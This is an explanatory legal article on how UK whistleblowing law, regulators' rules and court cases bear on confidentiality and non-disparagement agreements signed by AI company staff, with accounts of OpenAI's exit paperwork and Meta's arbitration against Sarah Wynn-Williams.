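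The FCA offers model wording, and a firm that uses it can rely on that as evidence of compliance. The wording expressly covers protected disclosures about matters the worker has already disclosed to someone else, so a worker who has complained to a manager can see that the settlement does not stop them from taking the same complaint to a regulator.

A firm also must not ask workers for a warranty that would require them to reveal that they have made a protected disclosure, or to state that they know of nothing that could form the basis of one. Asking is a breach even if the worker refuses. Read literally, the first ban might not cover a warranty that the worker has made *no* protected disclosure. But a worker who had made one would have to refuse the warranty, lie, or reveal the disclosure, and the rule is meant to prevent firms from making workers reveal it.

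Under FCA rules, firms must also not use "measures intended to prevent workers from making protected disclosures". This could cover threats and repayment terms as well as express bans. The FCA would have to show that the firm intended to prevent disclosures, whereas the SRA can object to a repayment term because of its effect alone.

The FCA's glossary defines a *settlement agreement* as any agreement between a firm and a worker to settle a potential tribunal claim, other court proceedings or an employment dispute. A COT3 should therefore count, but an employment contract or an equity award agreement with a parent company does not. A bank could therefore comply with SYSC 18.5 while leaving a blanket confidentiality clause in its employment contracts. *Whistleblowing in the financial services sector*, a law firm's summary, describes other duties that partly make up for this. Firms must tell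 their UK staff that they can go straight to the FCA without first raising a concern internally, and must inform the regulator if they lose a whistleblowing claim in a tribunal.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, has similar rules. According to Protect, both regulators prohibit employers from including gagging clauses, or warranties that the worker knows of no wrongdoing, in settlement agreements. Either regulator can take action against a firm that breaks its rules. Whether the clause binds the worker still depends on section 43J.

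### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Acas advises employers to use confidentiality clauses only when necessary, advice the SRA quotes approvingly in its review. An employer might ask, for example, whether the information is already public, or whether the worker would have to keep it confidential anyway. Acas also advises against using an NDA to stop a worker from reporting discrimination or harassment, according to Mondaq's *Non Disclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Workplace Harassment and Discrimination Situations*. The same article mentions best practice guidance on confidentiality agreements in discrimination cases from the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Great Britain's equality regulator.

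The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, has a practice note on NDAs that aim to hide someone's conduct rather than protect commercial secrets. Its central point, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Chancery Lane issues practice note on non-disclosure agreements*, is that a solicitor's duty to the court and the administration of justice takes precedence over the duty to act in the client's best interests. The government also publishes guidance for public bodies that settle with their own staff. This guidance could matter to a researcher leaving the government's AI Security Institute, but it does not apply to private companies.

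These documents are easy to confuse, partly because lawyers cite them side by side:

| Document | Status | Where | Who has to follow it | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRA codes of conduct | Binding professional rules | England and Wales | Solicitors, law firms and others the SRA regulates | Anything from a letter of advice to tribunal proceedings |
| SRA warning notice | Explains how the SRA applies its rules | England and Wales | The same people, in practice | The SRA may find a breach of the codes |
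| FCA rule, SYSC 18.5 | Binding rule | UK | Financial firms within its scope | The FCA can take action against the firm |
| Acas guidance on NDAs | Advice | Great Britain | No one | No penalty |
| EHRC guidance on NDAs | Advice | Great Britain | No one | No penalty, though discrimination law still applies |
| Law Society practice note | Advice | England and Wales | No one | No penalty, unless the solicitor also breaks the codes |
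| Government guidance on public-sector settlements | Guidance to public bodies | Depends on the body | No private employer | Nothing for a private company |

Acas's advice is still useful in negotiations. A worker's solicitor can quote it when asking an employer to drop an unnecessary clause, and the employer may find it awkward to explain why it disagrees.

### An AI company and its American documents

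An AI company that is not also a regulated financial firm has no regulator that decides what its settlement agreements must say. It can leave out the sentence that a bank must include, and it can ask for the warranty that a bank may not request. If the head of personnel at its London office, who is not a lawyer, downloads a template and sends it to a departing researcher, the SRA has no power over that person or the company. An in-house solicitor who drafts or reviews the same document must follow the SRA's rules.

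The worker's independent adviser on a settlement agreement is often also a solicitor but doesn't have to be, and a COT3 doesn't require an independent adviser. Scottish solicitors in the Edinburgh office answer to a different regulator. The SRA has called for common guidance across the legal professions in England and Wales. The regulator for patent and trade mark attorneys opposed common guidance because it saw no firm evidence that misuse of NDAs was widespread.

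Much of what in-house lawyers know is legally privileged, which usually rules out a protected disclosure if they want to blow the whistle themselves. Protect told the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, that an in-house lawyer who signs a settlement agreement cannot rely on section 43J to disclose privileged information. Protect wants these lawyers to be able to make protected disclosures to the SRA or the board, which could then alert the right regulator. For now, an AI company's lawyer who learns about a concealed safety failure while advising on it may have fewer options than the engineer who discovered it.

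American documents raise a further question, because a lawyer in San Francisco who is not registered with the SRA has no duty to follow its warning notice. Imagine that such a lawyer writes a leaving agreement for the whole group, with this carve-out:

> Nothing in this Agreement prohibits Employee from reporting possible violations of law to any federal, state or local agency.

A US lawyer has good reason to include an exception for reports to federal, state or local agencies, since US rules penalise some restrictive clauses. The exception is much less useful to a British employee, who would probably not think of the Health and Safety Executive as such an agency and might conclude that only American ones are covered. It also leaves out conversations with doctors and counsellors, and the wider disclosures that UK whistleblowing law sometimes protects. Section 43J may still help the employee,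 but they may never find that out.

The SRA's rules apply when a solicitor it regulates is involved. An in-house solicitor in London who adapts the document for British staff, or an English firm that negotiates it or threatens to enforce it, is dealing with an NDA as the SRA defines it. It should be no defence that head office wrote it. The solicitor ought to add a carve-out that makes sense in the UK or, if the company refuses, consider whether they can keep acting. If the US parent sends its agreement directly to the worker and no SRA-regulated lawyer handles it, nobody involved answers to the SRA. The worker can reduce that risk by asking an English solicitor to review the document, though the usual few hundred pounds may not pay for advice on US law as well.

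### A carve-out that workers can use

A solicitor could put something like this in a settlement agreement for a worker in England:

> (1) Nothing in this or any other agreement between the Employee and the Company or its group stops the Employee from:
>
> (a) making a protected disclosure under Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996, whether or not the Employee has raised the matter before;
>
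> (b) reporting a suspected crime to the police or another law enforcement body, or helping with an investigation or prosecution;
>
> (c) contacting a regulator in any country or answering its questions;
>
> (d) speaking in confidence to a lawyer, tax adviser, doctor or counsellor;
>
> (e) saying anything else that the law requires, or that it allows despite a promise of secrecy.
>
> (2) The Employee may do any of these things without permission and without telling the Company.
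>
> (3) None of these things is a breach of any agreement. The Company and its group will not refuse, reduce, cancel or reclaim any pay, shares or other benefit because of them.
>
> (4) The Employee does not confirm anywhere in this agreement whether they have made such a disclosure or know of anything to disclose.
>
> (5) This clause prevails over any conflicting term.

The opening words refer to other agreements so that the carve-out also applies to earlier promises, such as those in the employment contract. The UK company cannot bind its parent just by mentioning the group, so a worker with equity should ask the parent to sign too.

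Paragraph (a) uses the statutory term, which is precise but means little to most people, so paragraphs (b) and (c) name the people and bodies a worker is most likely to need to tell. They also allow more than the whistleblowing rules do, because the worker does not have to show that a regulator is a prescribed person or that the report is in the public interest. An employer may object that (c) would let someone send trade secrets to any regulator in the world. A fair compromise would limit (c) to information reasonably relevant to the concern.

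Paragraph (d) follows the SRA's list of confidential advisers. Paragraph (e) covers the newer laws on crime, harassment and discrimination without listing them, so the clause should not go out of date when the rules change in January. The drawback is that the worker has to find out what the law allows. A solicitor with time could add examples, such as the right under section 17 to tell a partner about a crime.

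Part (2) removes any duty to ask or notify the company, because such a duty could cause a worker to lose their anonymity. Part (3) deals with money, where section 43J is least certain. It replaces a difficult argument about the word "preclude" with a plain promise, which the worker could enforce by suing for breach of contract. Part (4) adopts by agreement what the FCA requires of banks, and part (5) stops a broad warranty or non-disparagement clause from overriding the other parts.

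Someone leaving an AI company might ask for one more line:

> (f) telling [a named public body] about a serious risk to the public that the Employee reasonably believes the Company's AI systems pose.

This line would allow a warning that falls outside the statutory list of wrongdoing, such as a forecast that a system will become dangerous. The company would probably want to keep source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) confidential, and it could do so without defeating the line's purpose. The line would not make the warning a protected disclosure, so if the company punished a worker for it, the worker would have to sue for breach of contract instead of bringing a whistleblowing claim.

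## If no statute voids the clause, will a court enforce it?

A court will usually enforce the clause, but it can refuse if the public interest in a particular disclosure outweighs the promise of secrecy. This public interest defence matters most for warnings that no statute covers, such as a researcher's general prediction that a lawful AI system will prove dangerous.

Judges developed the public interest defence case by case, and it is in force now. Where English law governs the agreement, the defence applies regardless of when the agreement was made or who the other party is, so it can cover promises to clients and investors as well as to employers. The leading cases are English, but courts in Scotland and Northern Ireland also accept that the public interest can override confidentiality.

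### From falsified sales notes to breathalysers

The clerk in *Gartside v Outram* (1856) said his employer was falsifying sales notes to deceive customers. The judge thought a clerk in that position could tell the customers, because an employer cannot make anyone "the confidant of a crime or a fraud". The customers had an obvious claim to know because they were losing money.

In *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* (1967), a sales manager resigned, took confidential documents and gave them to a newspaper. He said the company had failed to register agreements as competition law required. The Court of Appeal let his defence go to trial. It held that the exception to the duty of confidence covered any misconduct serious enough that someone ought to disclose it in the public interest, not just crime and fraud. Lord Denning added that the recipient must have a proper interest in the information.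 That would often mean a regulator, but he accepted that some misconduct could justify going to the press.

Unlike those two decisions, *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985) helps someone who has no misconduct to report. Lion made a device that police used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath, and two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the device's accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because an unreliable device could lead to wrongful convictions. Lord Justice Griffiths said that it might be "vital in the public interest" to publish part of a company's confidential information even if the company had done nothing wrong, though he expected such cases to be exceptional.

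*Lion* is the closest precedent for a warning about an AI system. The device was lawful, the evidence came from internal documents that outsiders could not get, and the people at risk had no dealings with the company. But the police were already using the device to convict people, and a court may give less weight to a prediction about a system that nobody has used yet.

### Freedom of expression and the weight of a promise

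Under the Human Rights Act 1998, which applies across the UK, a court must ask whether restricting speech is "necessary in a democratic society", which means weighing the restriction against its purpose. Someone who wants to speak no longer has to start by finding an exception to confidentiality.

This has helped journalists less than they hoped. In *Brevan Howard Asset Management LLP v Reuters Limited & Anr* (2017), a hedge fund manager had sent documents in confidence to 36 potential investors, and some of the information reached Reuters. The first judge accepted that hedge funds were a matter of public interest, since public pension funds invest in them, but thought that managers would be less candid with investors if newspapers could print what they disclosed. He granted an injunction, and the Court of Appeal upheld it. The appeal judges said Reuters had to show that "it is in the public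 interest that the duty of confidence should be breached", not just that the information was a matter of public interest.

The same judgment compares two earlier cases. In 2001 a court allowed publication of a report by the accountants Deloitte that criticised plans for a public-private partnership on the London Underground, despite signed confidentiality undertakings. The published version left out the commercially sensitive details. In 2007 a court stopped the *Financial Times* from publishing a memorandum full of detailed figures about Northern Rock, a bank that was trying to arrange a rescue. A court is therefore more likely to allow a disclosure if everything the public does not need to know has been removed.

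An express promise makes the defence harder, especially if it settles a dispute. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), five employees had accused a senior executive of misconduct and settled for substantial sums. Each agreement bound both parties to secrecy, according to 5RB's *ABC v Telegraph* (2018), a note from a barristers' chambers whose members acted for both sides. The *Telegraph* wanted to publish the allegations. The first judge refused to stop it, but the Court of Appeal granted an injunction until trial that covered details of the alleged incidents and the terms and negotiation of the settlements.

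The appeal judges thought the first judge had overlooked the legitimate role of NDAs in settling disputes. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Philip Green and non-disclosure agreements* (2018), they said a promise of secrecy carries particular force if the parties made it without improper pressure and "with the benefit of independent legal advice". Such a promise may outweigh the freedom of expression of a party who wants to publish. Two of the five employees supported the injunction, one to protect their own privacy.

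The agreements also had carve-outs for legitimate disclosures, including reports of crime. Bridgman Baker (2018), in *ABC v Telegraph Media Group*, lists these among the features that counted in favour of the injunction. A carve-out can therefore help the employer as well as the worker, because a court is more willing to enforce a clause that leaves the police and regulators free to act. Most workers should still ask for one, but a worker who expects to speak publicly should negotiate express permission to do so, since a carve-out for regulators may strengthen the ban on talking to anyone else.

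A confidentiality promise in an employment contract is probably easier to override. The worker usually signs it without legal advice, before any dispute exists, and gets no separate payment for silence.

*ABC* was only an interim ruling on limited evidence. Days later Lord Hain used parliamentary privilege to name the executive as the retailer Sir Philip Green. The case summary *Arcadia Group Ltd and Others v Telegraph Media Group Ltd* records that the court let the claimants withdraw in February 2019. No trial therefore tested the defence. Section 202A would void much of the secrecy about harassment in similar agreements signed by employees in Great Britain after it came into force, unless the agreements were excepted. The court's reasoning would still apply to a settlement that stopped an engineer from talking about a dangerous product.

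### Evidence and the right recipient

The High Court's *Saab v Dangate and others* (2019) is relevant to anyone thinking of handing over files in bulk. The owners of FBME Bank had hired private investigators after FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, made allegations about the bank. The allegations concerned money laundering, and the investigators were former Scotland Yard detectives, according to 7KBW's *Saab v Dangate Consulting Ltd & Ors* (2019). After the owners failed to pay them, the investigators gave information to lawyers, the Cypriot authorities and FinCEN, and one spoke to a reporter. The investigators said they had acted in the public interest.

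Mrs Justice Cockerill rejected the defence. She accepted that the authorities could be proper recipients but found that the reporter and the lawyers were not. The investigators had made what the official summary calls a "document dump", and she thought the public interest would rarely justify disclosure on that scale. Their evidence was partly hearsay, and FinCEN had already raised several of the problems. She held that even someone who alerts an investigating body needs some evidence, and that an honest but unreasonable belief is not enough.

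She also held that the defence did not cover past misconduct, which whistleblowing law does cover. A worker with proof of a fraud that ended last year is therefore better off relying on the statute if possible. A hazardous AI model that is still in use does not count as past misconduct, even if the company tested it months ago.

The investigators had separately promised to tell the owners' lawyers before disclosing anything. The defence did not excuse them from that promise, because giving notice would not have prevented disclosure. A worker who had made a similar promise could therefore be justified in telling a public body about a danger and still be in breach for not warning the employer first.

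More encouragingly for safety researchers, courts respect a professional's "objective and considered judgment", according to the summary. The authority for this is *W v Egdell* (1990), in which a psychiatrist sent the authorities a report on a dangerous patient against the patient's wishes. The psychiatrist was warning about what the patient might do, not exposing misconduct. A careful assessment by a qualified AI researcher might get similar respect, though judges have far more experience of psychiatric evidence than of forecasts about AI.

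No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the defence to a worker who warned about a danger that broke no law. In *Illiquidx Limited v Altana Wealth & Ors* (2026), for example, the Court of Appeal mainly considered whether commercial information was already public.

### Trade secrets

An employer may also sue, even without a contract, under the *Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018*, in force across the UK since 9 June 2018. These protect information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Source code will often qualify, but a bad safety result is more debatable because much of the value of keeping it secret may lie in avoiding embarrassment.

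The regulations implement an EU directive on trade secrets. Article 5 of the directive requires courts to dismiss a claim against a whistleblower who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. It also makes exceptions for freedom of expression and for workers who disclose trade secrets to their representatives.

The UK regulations do not repeat these exceptions. Before they took effect, Protect warned that leaving out clear protection for whistleblowers could deter people from coming forward and would leave trade union representatives unsure of their position. The Intellectual Property Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018* (2018) said that existing UK law already implemented some of the directive's provisions.

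The gap is smaller than it looks. Regulation 3, as originally made in 2018, treats disclosure of a trade secret as unlawful where it is a breach of confidence, and there should be no breach if the public interest defence excuses the disclosure. The regulation also lets owners use wider remedies from the law of confidence only if those remedies comply with safeguards in Article 1 of the directive, which lists Article 5. The whistleblower exception therefore applies through a cross-reference, which is little use to a worker reading the regulations without a lawyer.

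Even the directive's wording would not clearly cover a danger that breaks no law. A researcher with no wrongdoing to reveal would have to rely on *Lion* or on freedom of expression.

### What an employer can ask for

An employer that learns of a planned disclosure in time will usually ask for an interim injunction, an order to stay silent until trial. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act, it must normally show that it is likely to win at trial. Courts accept a lower likelihood if publication would do extremely serious harm before anyone can settle the facts, which was one of the considerations in *ABC*.

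Employers often get warning of a story because newspapers ask them for comment. Reuters agreed to give Brevan Howard six hours' notice before publishing. The claimants in *ABC* went to court immediately after the *Telegraph* contacted them. An interim injunction also binds other people who know about it, so a second newspaper can't print the story instead. Anyone who disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court.

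The employer may also want its documents back. In 2025 an engineering company told the High Court that a former employee had kept its trade secrets, and asked for "imaging" orders, which let experts copy data from devices (the National Archives' *Darchem Engineering Limited v Andrew Richardson*).

Judges sometimes discourage such applications. In *Sinclair Pharmaceuticals Limited v Jayne Katherine Burrell & Anor* (2025), a company asked the High Court for an injunction against two people, one of them its general counsel. They had sent disputed materials to an employment tribunal, probably to pre-empt the application. Legal Futures' *Lawyers criticised for injunction application against general counsel* reports that the judge thought they were "inviting trouble". But after the two promised not to read the materials unless they received them through the tribunal case, he paused the High Court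 case and urged the parties to agree to end it.

Once the information is public, the employer can claim damages, but it has to prove a loss, and it may find it hard to show how much a damaging article cost it. This gives employers a reason to seek an injunction early, and to set out in settlement agreements what happens to the money if the worker talks.

Otherwise the employer may have to keep paying. In *Duchy Farm Kennels Ltd v Steels* (2020), the employer had agreed in a COT3 to pay a former employee £15,000 in 47 weekly instalments, and both sides promised to keep the settlement confidential. The employee told another former employee about the settlement and the amount, and the managing director found out. The employer stopped paying after £2,960.

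In *Duchy Farm Kennels Ltd v Steels*, the High Court held that an employer still owed a former employee the rest of his settlement money, even though he had knowingly broken the confidentiality clause. According to Gullick (2020), confidentiality was not central to the agreement, neither party was well known, and the employer faced no significant commercial risk, so the breach was not serious enough to release the employer from the agreement.

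The judge said the parties could have reached a different result by making confidentiality a "condition", a term so important that any breach lets the other side end the agreement, or by requiring the employee to repay some or all of the money after a breach. Section 43J should make such a repayment term unenforceable if the worker made a protected disclosure. If the statute did not protect the disclosure, the worker could still argue that the repayment was a penalty or that the public interest justified the disclosure. But if payment depends on silence and the worker never promised to stay silent, it is uncertain whether the public interest defence would help, because the company would be keeping its money rather than asking a court to stop anyone from speaking.

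### How the defence compares with section 43J

| | Section 43J | Public interest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Workers, in agreements with their employer | Anyone who owes a duty of confidence, including a newspaper that receives the information |
| What it covers | The listed kinds of wrongdoing, if the worker's belief is reasonable and the recipient qualifies | Any sufficiently important matter, if there is evidence and the recipient has a proper interest |
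| Certainty | Parliament set the tests, but their application can be hard to predict | Lower, because a judge weighs all the circumstances |
| Burden | The worker must show that the disclosure was protected | The person who spoke must justify it, but an employer seeking an interim injunction must normally show that it is likely to win |
| Cost | Each side usually pays its own costs in a tribunal; the loser usually pays in court | The loser usually pays in court |
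| Protection from dismissal | Yes, through separate rights in the 1996 Act | None |

Section 43J does not stop an employer from suing a worker in the High Court. If the employer sues first, the worker may have to raise section 43J there, and a sensible lawyer would also plead the public interest defence.

The last row matters most to someone who still works for the company. An employee dismissed for a disclosure the statute does not protect might bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. The employer would answer that it could no longer trust someone who had disclosed its secrets, and a tribunal might agree.

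### A company withholds its safety tests

Suppose an AI company in London tests a new model, and in 12 of 200 trials the model gives an untrained user workable instructions for making a toxic gas. The company releases the model anyway and publishes a safety report that leaves out those trials. No law requires it to publish them, and nothing in the report is false. A researcher complains to a manager, who does nothing. The researcher's contract forbids disclosing "any information about the Company".

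The researcher first sends a four-page summary to the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Under section 43J, the trials are specific evidence that may tend to show a danger to people's health or safety. If the institute is not a prescribed person for this subject, the researcher must meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosure. The complaint to the manager meets one of these conditions, and a public body with relevant expertise is a reasonable recipient. If the researcher also meets the other conditions, the disclosure is probably protected and the clause cannot forbid it.

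The public interest defence looks strong here too. The institute has a proper interest in the results, the danger is current, and the researcher has sent evidence but not the rest of the company's files. The company would have a better case if the institute already had the results, or if the researcher had sent the whole test archive.

The answer is less clear if the researcher has no toxic gas trials, only a trend in test scores that suggests the next model may be impossible to control. A warning based on that trend is probably too general for section 43J to apply. Under *Lion*, the lack of wrongdoing does not rule out the defence, and *Egdell* gives some support for a careful professional warning to a public body. But after *Saab*, the researcher would need to explain why the scores support the forecast, and a court might still disagree.

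If the researcher takes the original results to a newspaper, the complaint to the manager still meets one of the conditions for wider disclosure, so section 43J does not automatically require the researcher to go to the institute first. But a tribunal would ask whether going to the press was reasonable. The researcher would have a much stronger case if the institute had received the results two months earlier and done nothing while the public continued to use the model than if the researcher had gone to the press on the day of the tests.

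The newspaper would probably ask the company for comment, and the company could apply for an injunction that afternoon. *Lion* would be the newspaper's best precedent. The newspaper could also argue that the safety report had given the public a misleading impression of the model. The company would reply that the results should have gone to the institute, and that publishing the prompts would help people make the gas. The newspaper could answer the second point by reporting the number of failures and the company's decision to withhold them, without printing the prompts or the model's answers.

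The company would have a stronger case if the researcher had left under a settlement agreement, with independent advice and a carve-out for public bodies. It could then cite *ABC* to argue that the researcher had chosen to accept money in return for not going to the press. Section 43J would still override the agreement if the disclosure to the newspaper was protected. If it was not protected, a court might let the newspaper publish because of the danger to the public, but a researcher who still worked for the company could lose their job over the article.

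## What have AI companies asked their staff to sign?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and warned in its paperwork that anyone who refused could lose their equity. Meta, which also develops AI, obtained a similar promise in 2017 from a departing policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams. It has been enforcing that promise since March 2025, although she now lives in London. Both companies are American, and their documents do not show what Anthropic or Google DeepMind puts in its London contracts.

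### OpenAI's leaving agreement

People who leave a technology company early expect to lose their unvested equity but keep the vested part, which they have already earned. Business Insider describes the usual bargain as a lower starting salary for the chance of a large gain later. It quotes Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

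OpenAI's leaving papers contained that threat. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her articles. The leaving agreement had confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. It barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and admitting that the agreement existed was also a breach.

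That last restriction made the silence hard to detect. A job candidate might ring a former employee to ask how seriously OpenAI took safety, hear no criticism, and be unable to tell whether the former employee had none or had signed an agreement not to voice it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied a day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it but should have.

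Vox then published company documents that made this harder to accept. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Business Insider reports that one of them, dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Piper found that its wording gave the holding company almost arbitrary power. Because the power over equity was in the holding company's founding documents, OpenAI could not blame it on an old personnel template, though Altman's signature does not prove that he read every clause.

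Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the leaving agreement. He expected to lose his equity as a result, which he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, but he avoided an additional promise not to criticise the company. That promise would have stopped him from saying even that OpenAI was careless about safety.

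Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It said it would not enforce their non-disparagement clauses or their promises not to recruit its staff. A spokesperson said the company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause bound both sides.

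On those terms Kokotajlo lost nothing by refusing, but he could not have known that at the time. Altman may well be right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the clause could still deter criticism because departing workers risked losing much of their wealth if the company enforced it. The release covered only criticism, so former employees were still bound by the confidentiality terms they had accepted on joining.

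### The complaint about reports to regulators

The argument in May was mostly about public criticism. In July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of also restricting reports to the authorities. They had filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. On 1 July 2024 they wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, urging an investigation, and copied in Senator Chuck Grassley's office, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

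The letter alleged that OpenAI's NDAs required staff to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and barred them from taking any government payment for whistleblowing, as reported in Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). The consent requirement would discourage reports because workers would have to reveal their plans to the company, which could then refuse. The SEC gives some whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and the ban on payment would remove that incentive without forbidding the report itself.

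Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) expressed concern that the company's employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements might be stopping employees from making "protected disclosures" to regulators. He used the phrase in its American sense, which does not depend on the tests in the Employment Rights Act 1996.

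The whistleblowers did not name themselves publicly, and their account of the NDAs remains an allegation. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty, so it is unclear whether OpenAI broke the US securities rule against impeding reports to the regulator.

### What Sarah Wynn-Williams signed

Wynn-Williams worked for Facebook, now Meta, from July 2011 until it dismissed her as director of global public policy on 24 August 2017. The fullest public account of her agreement is *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), which she filed against Meta in a US federal court. It quotes the important terms but gives her side of the case.

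She alleges that her manager, Joel Kaplan, sexually harassed her for years, and that Meta dismissed her while she was collecting evidence for its investigators. A Meta spokesman said in March 2025 that the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that an investigation at the time had found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

Two weeks after her dismissal she signed a severance agreement. Its non-disparagement clause barred her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about Meta, its managers and staff, its products, its finances, the way it ran its business, or her own employment and how it ended. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, says she made this promise in her first days at the company, but the complaint quotes it from the severance agreement.

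The clause has an exception for opinions she offers in good faith in her later work, but only if they are not disparaging and use no confidential information. The exception therefore permits little that the clause would otherwise forbid. The clause has no general exception for true statements.

Meta also made a narrower promise, not to issue internal or public statements criticising Wynn-Williams. She says Meta broke this promise when its spokesman and its head employment lawyer attacked her in 2025.

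Under another term, she could not recover money from any claim a government agency brought on her behalf. As quoted, the term covers compensation an agency might win for her. It does not mention rewards for giving an agency information, so it differs slightly from what OpenAI's whistleblowers described.

Disputes would go to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker chosen under the contract decides the case instead of a court. The agreement named the American Arbitration Association.

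Wynn-Williams says she had no real choice about signing. She was recovering from serious complications after childbirth, and the agreement preserved health cover for her and her two small children. It also preserved her right to reclaim more than $329,000 she had spent on company business, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. She says Meta eventually repaid $18,369.72 and still owes about $311,000.

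When she was dismissed, she also lost 13,167 unvested share units, worth about $8 million today. Unlike the forfeiture OpenAI threatened, this was an ordinary result of losing her job, not a response to anything she said. But it made her more dependent on whatever the severance agreement offered.

Meta told the court that she had accepted a $780,000 payout and agreed to arbitrate disputes like this one, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

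### Can staff rely on a company's public promises?

Wynn-Williams kept quiet for years. She says two public statements by the company changed her mind. In November 2018, Facebook announced that it would stop forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to arbitration. In 2022, Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require staff to sign "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them discussing workplace conduct.

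Wynn-Williams had helped organise the shareholder resolution the board was answering. Its backers asked Meta to commit to California's Silenced No More Act, which since January 2022 has barred employers from using leaving agreements to hide unlawful acts at work.

In April 2024 Sarah Wynn-Williams sent the SEC a 78-page report on sexual assault and Facebook's attempts to enter China. In December she signed a contract for a memoir, *Careless People*. She now argues that Meta's statements prevent the company from enforcing her severance agreement.

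Her argument has some appeal because the board's statement made no exception for former employees or old contracts. A reader could easily take it as a promise not to enforce old contracts against former employees. But the statement described employment agreements, and she had signed a severance agreement. It also described what Meta required of people, without saying that Meta gave up rights it already had. Her book also covers much more than conduct in the workplace.

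OpenAI's former employees were in a better position after May 2024 because the company wrote to them about their own agreements. A worker who wants to rely on a new company policy should likewise ask for a letter that names the old agreement and releases them from it. If the equity belongs to a separate company, that company should sign too.

### Five days from demand to order

Meta began an arbitration on 7 March 2025, four days before the US publication date of Wynn-Williams's book, and asked for an emergency order against her and her publisher, Macmillan. An emergency arbitrator can make temporary orders before the arbitrator who will decide the case is appointed. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on 11 March and ruled the next day.

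Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old employment records, although it knew where she lived and had another email address that she used. Macmillan did attend, and argued that it had never agreed to arbitrate, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025). Gowen ordered nothing against the publisher, but found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an emergency order.

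His order told Wynn-Williams to do the following until the arbitration ended:

- make no disparaging or critical comments about Meta, except as the severance agreement allowed;
- stop promoting the book, on a tour or otherwise;
- stop publishing or distributing it, as far as she controlled that;
- avoid repeating her earlier criticism, and retract it where she could.

The ban on criticism applied whether or not Wynn-Williams believed her statements to be true. In a libel case Meta would have had to contest the book's truth, but in a contract case it only had to show that she had promised not to criticise it. Its spokesman nevertheless said the ruling "affirms" that the book was false and defamatory. According to Wynn-Williams, the order made no findings about the book's contents.

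The book stayed on sale and reached the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list. Meta had a contract with the author but not with the publisher, so the publisher could keep selling the book even though the author could not discuss it publicly.

### Living under the order in Britain

A process server delivered the order to Wynn-Williams's home in London on 13 March. She challenged it five days later, and the same arbitrator rejected the challenge on 31 March. She says he suggested in his rejection that she was not allowed "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe", because the legislators might repeat her criticism in public.

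She testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April. Meta declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek sanctions over her testimony. She has turned down an invitation from the British Parliament and hundreds of others to talk about the book.

Wynn-Williams earns part of her living as a speaker on technology policy, including AI. Before British events, she told the organisers that she could not mention Meta or her book. Meta sent people to watch, and in March 2026 it accused her of "flagrant violations" because others at these events had referred to the book or held up a copy, and because organisers had used its cover in their publicity. A week later a second arbitrator, who will decide the full case, confirmed that she could speak on other subjects.

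In April the second arbitrator took a stricter view. He said that she had probably breached the order if she chose to appear where she knew, or should have known, that the book would be on sale or that her presence would encourage people to buy it. Her lawyers asked how this applied to the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, but he would not say.

She went to Hay on 31 May and sat silently through a panel session. At her request, the organisers had agreed not to sell the book. Meta asked for sanctions anyway, arguing that the other speakers were critics of the company and that her silence had drawn attention to the book. It also wanted a list from her of her future public appearances.

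This account comes from her lawyers, and Meta might describe the same events differently. The order's wording leaves room for the dispute because it bans her from "promoting" her bestseller, and almost any public appearance she makes might sell a few copies. A ban on saying specific things would have been fairly easy to follow.

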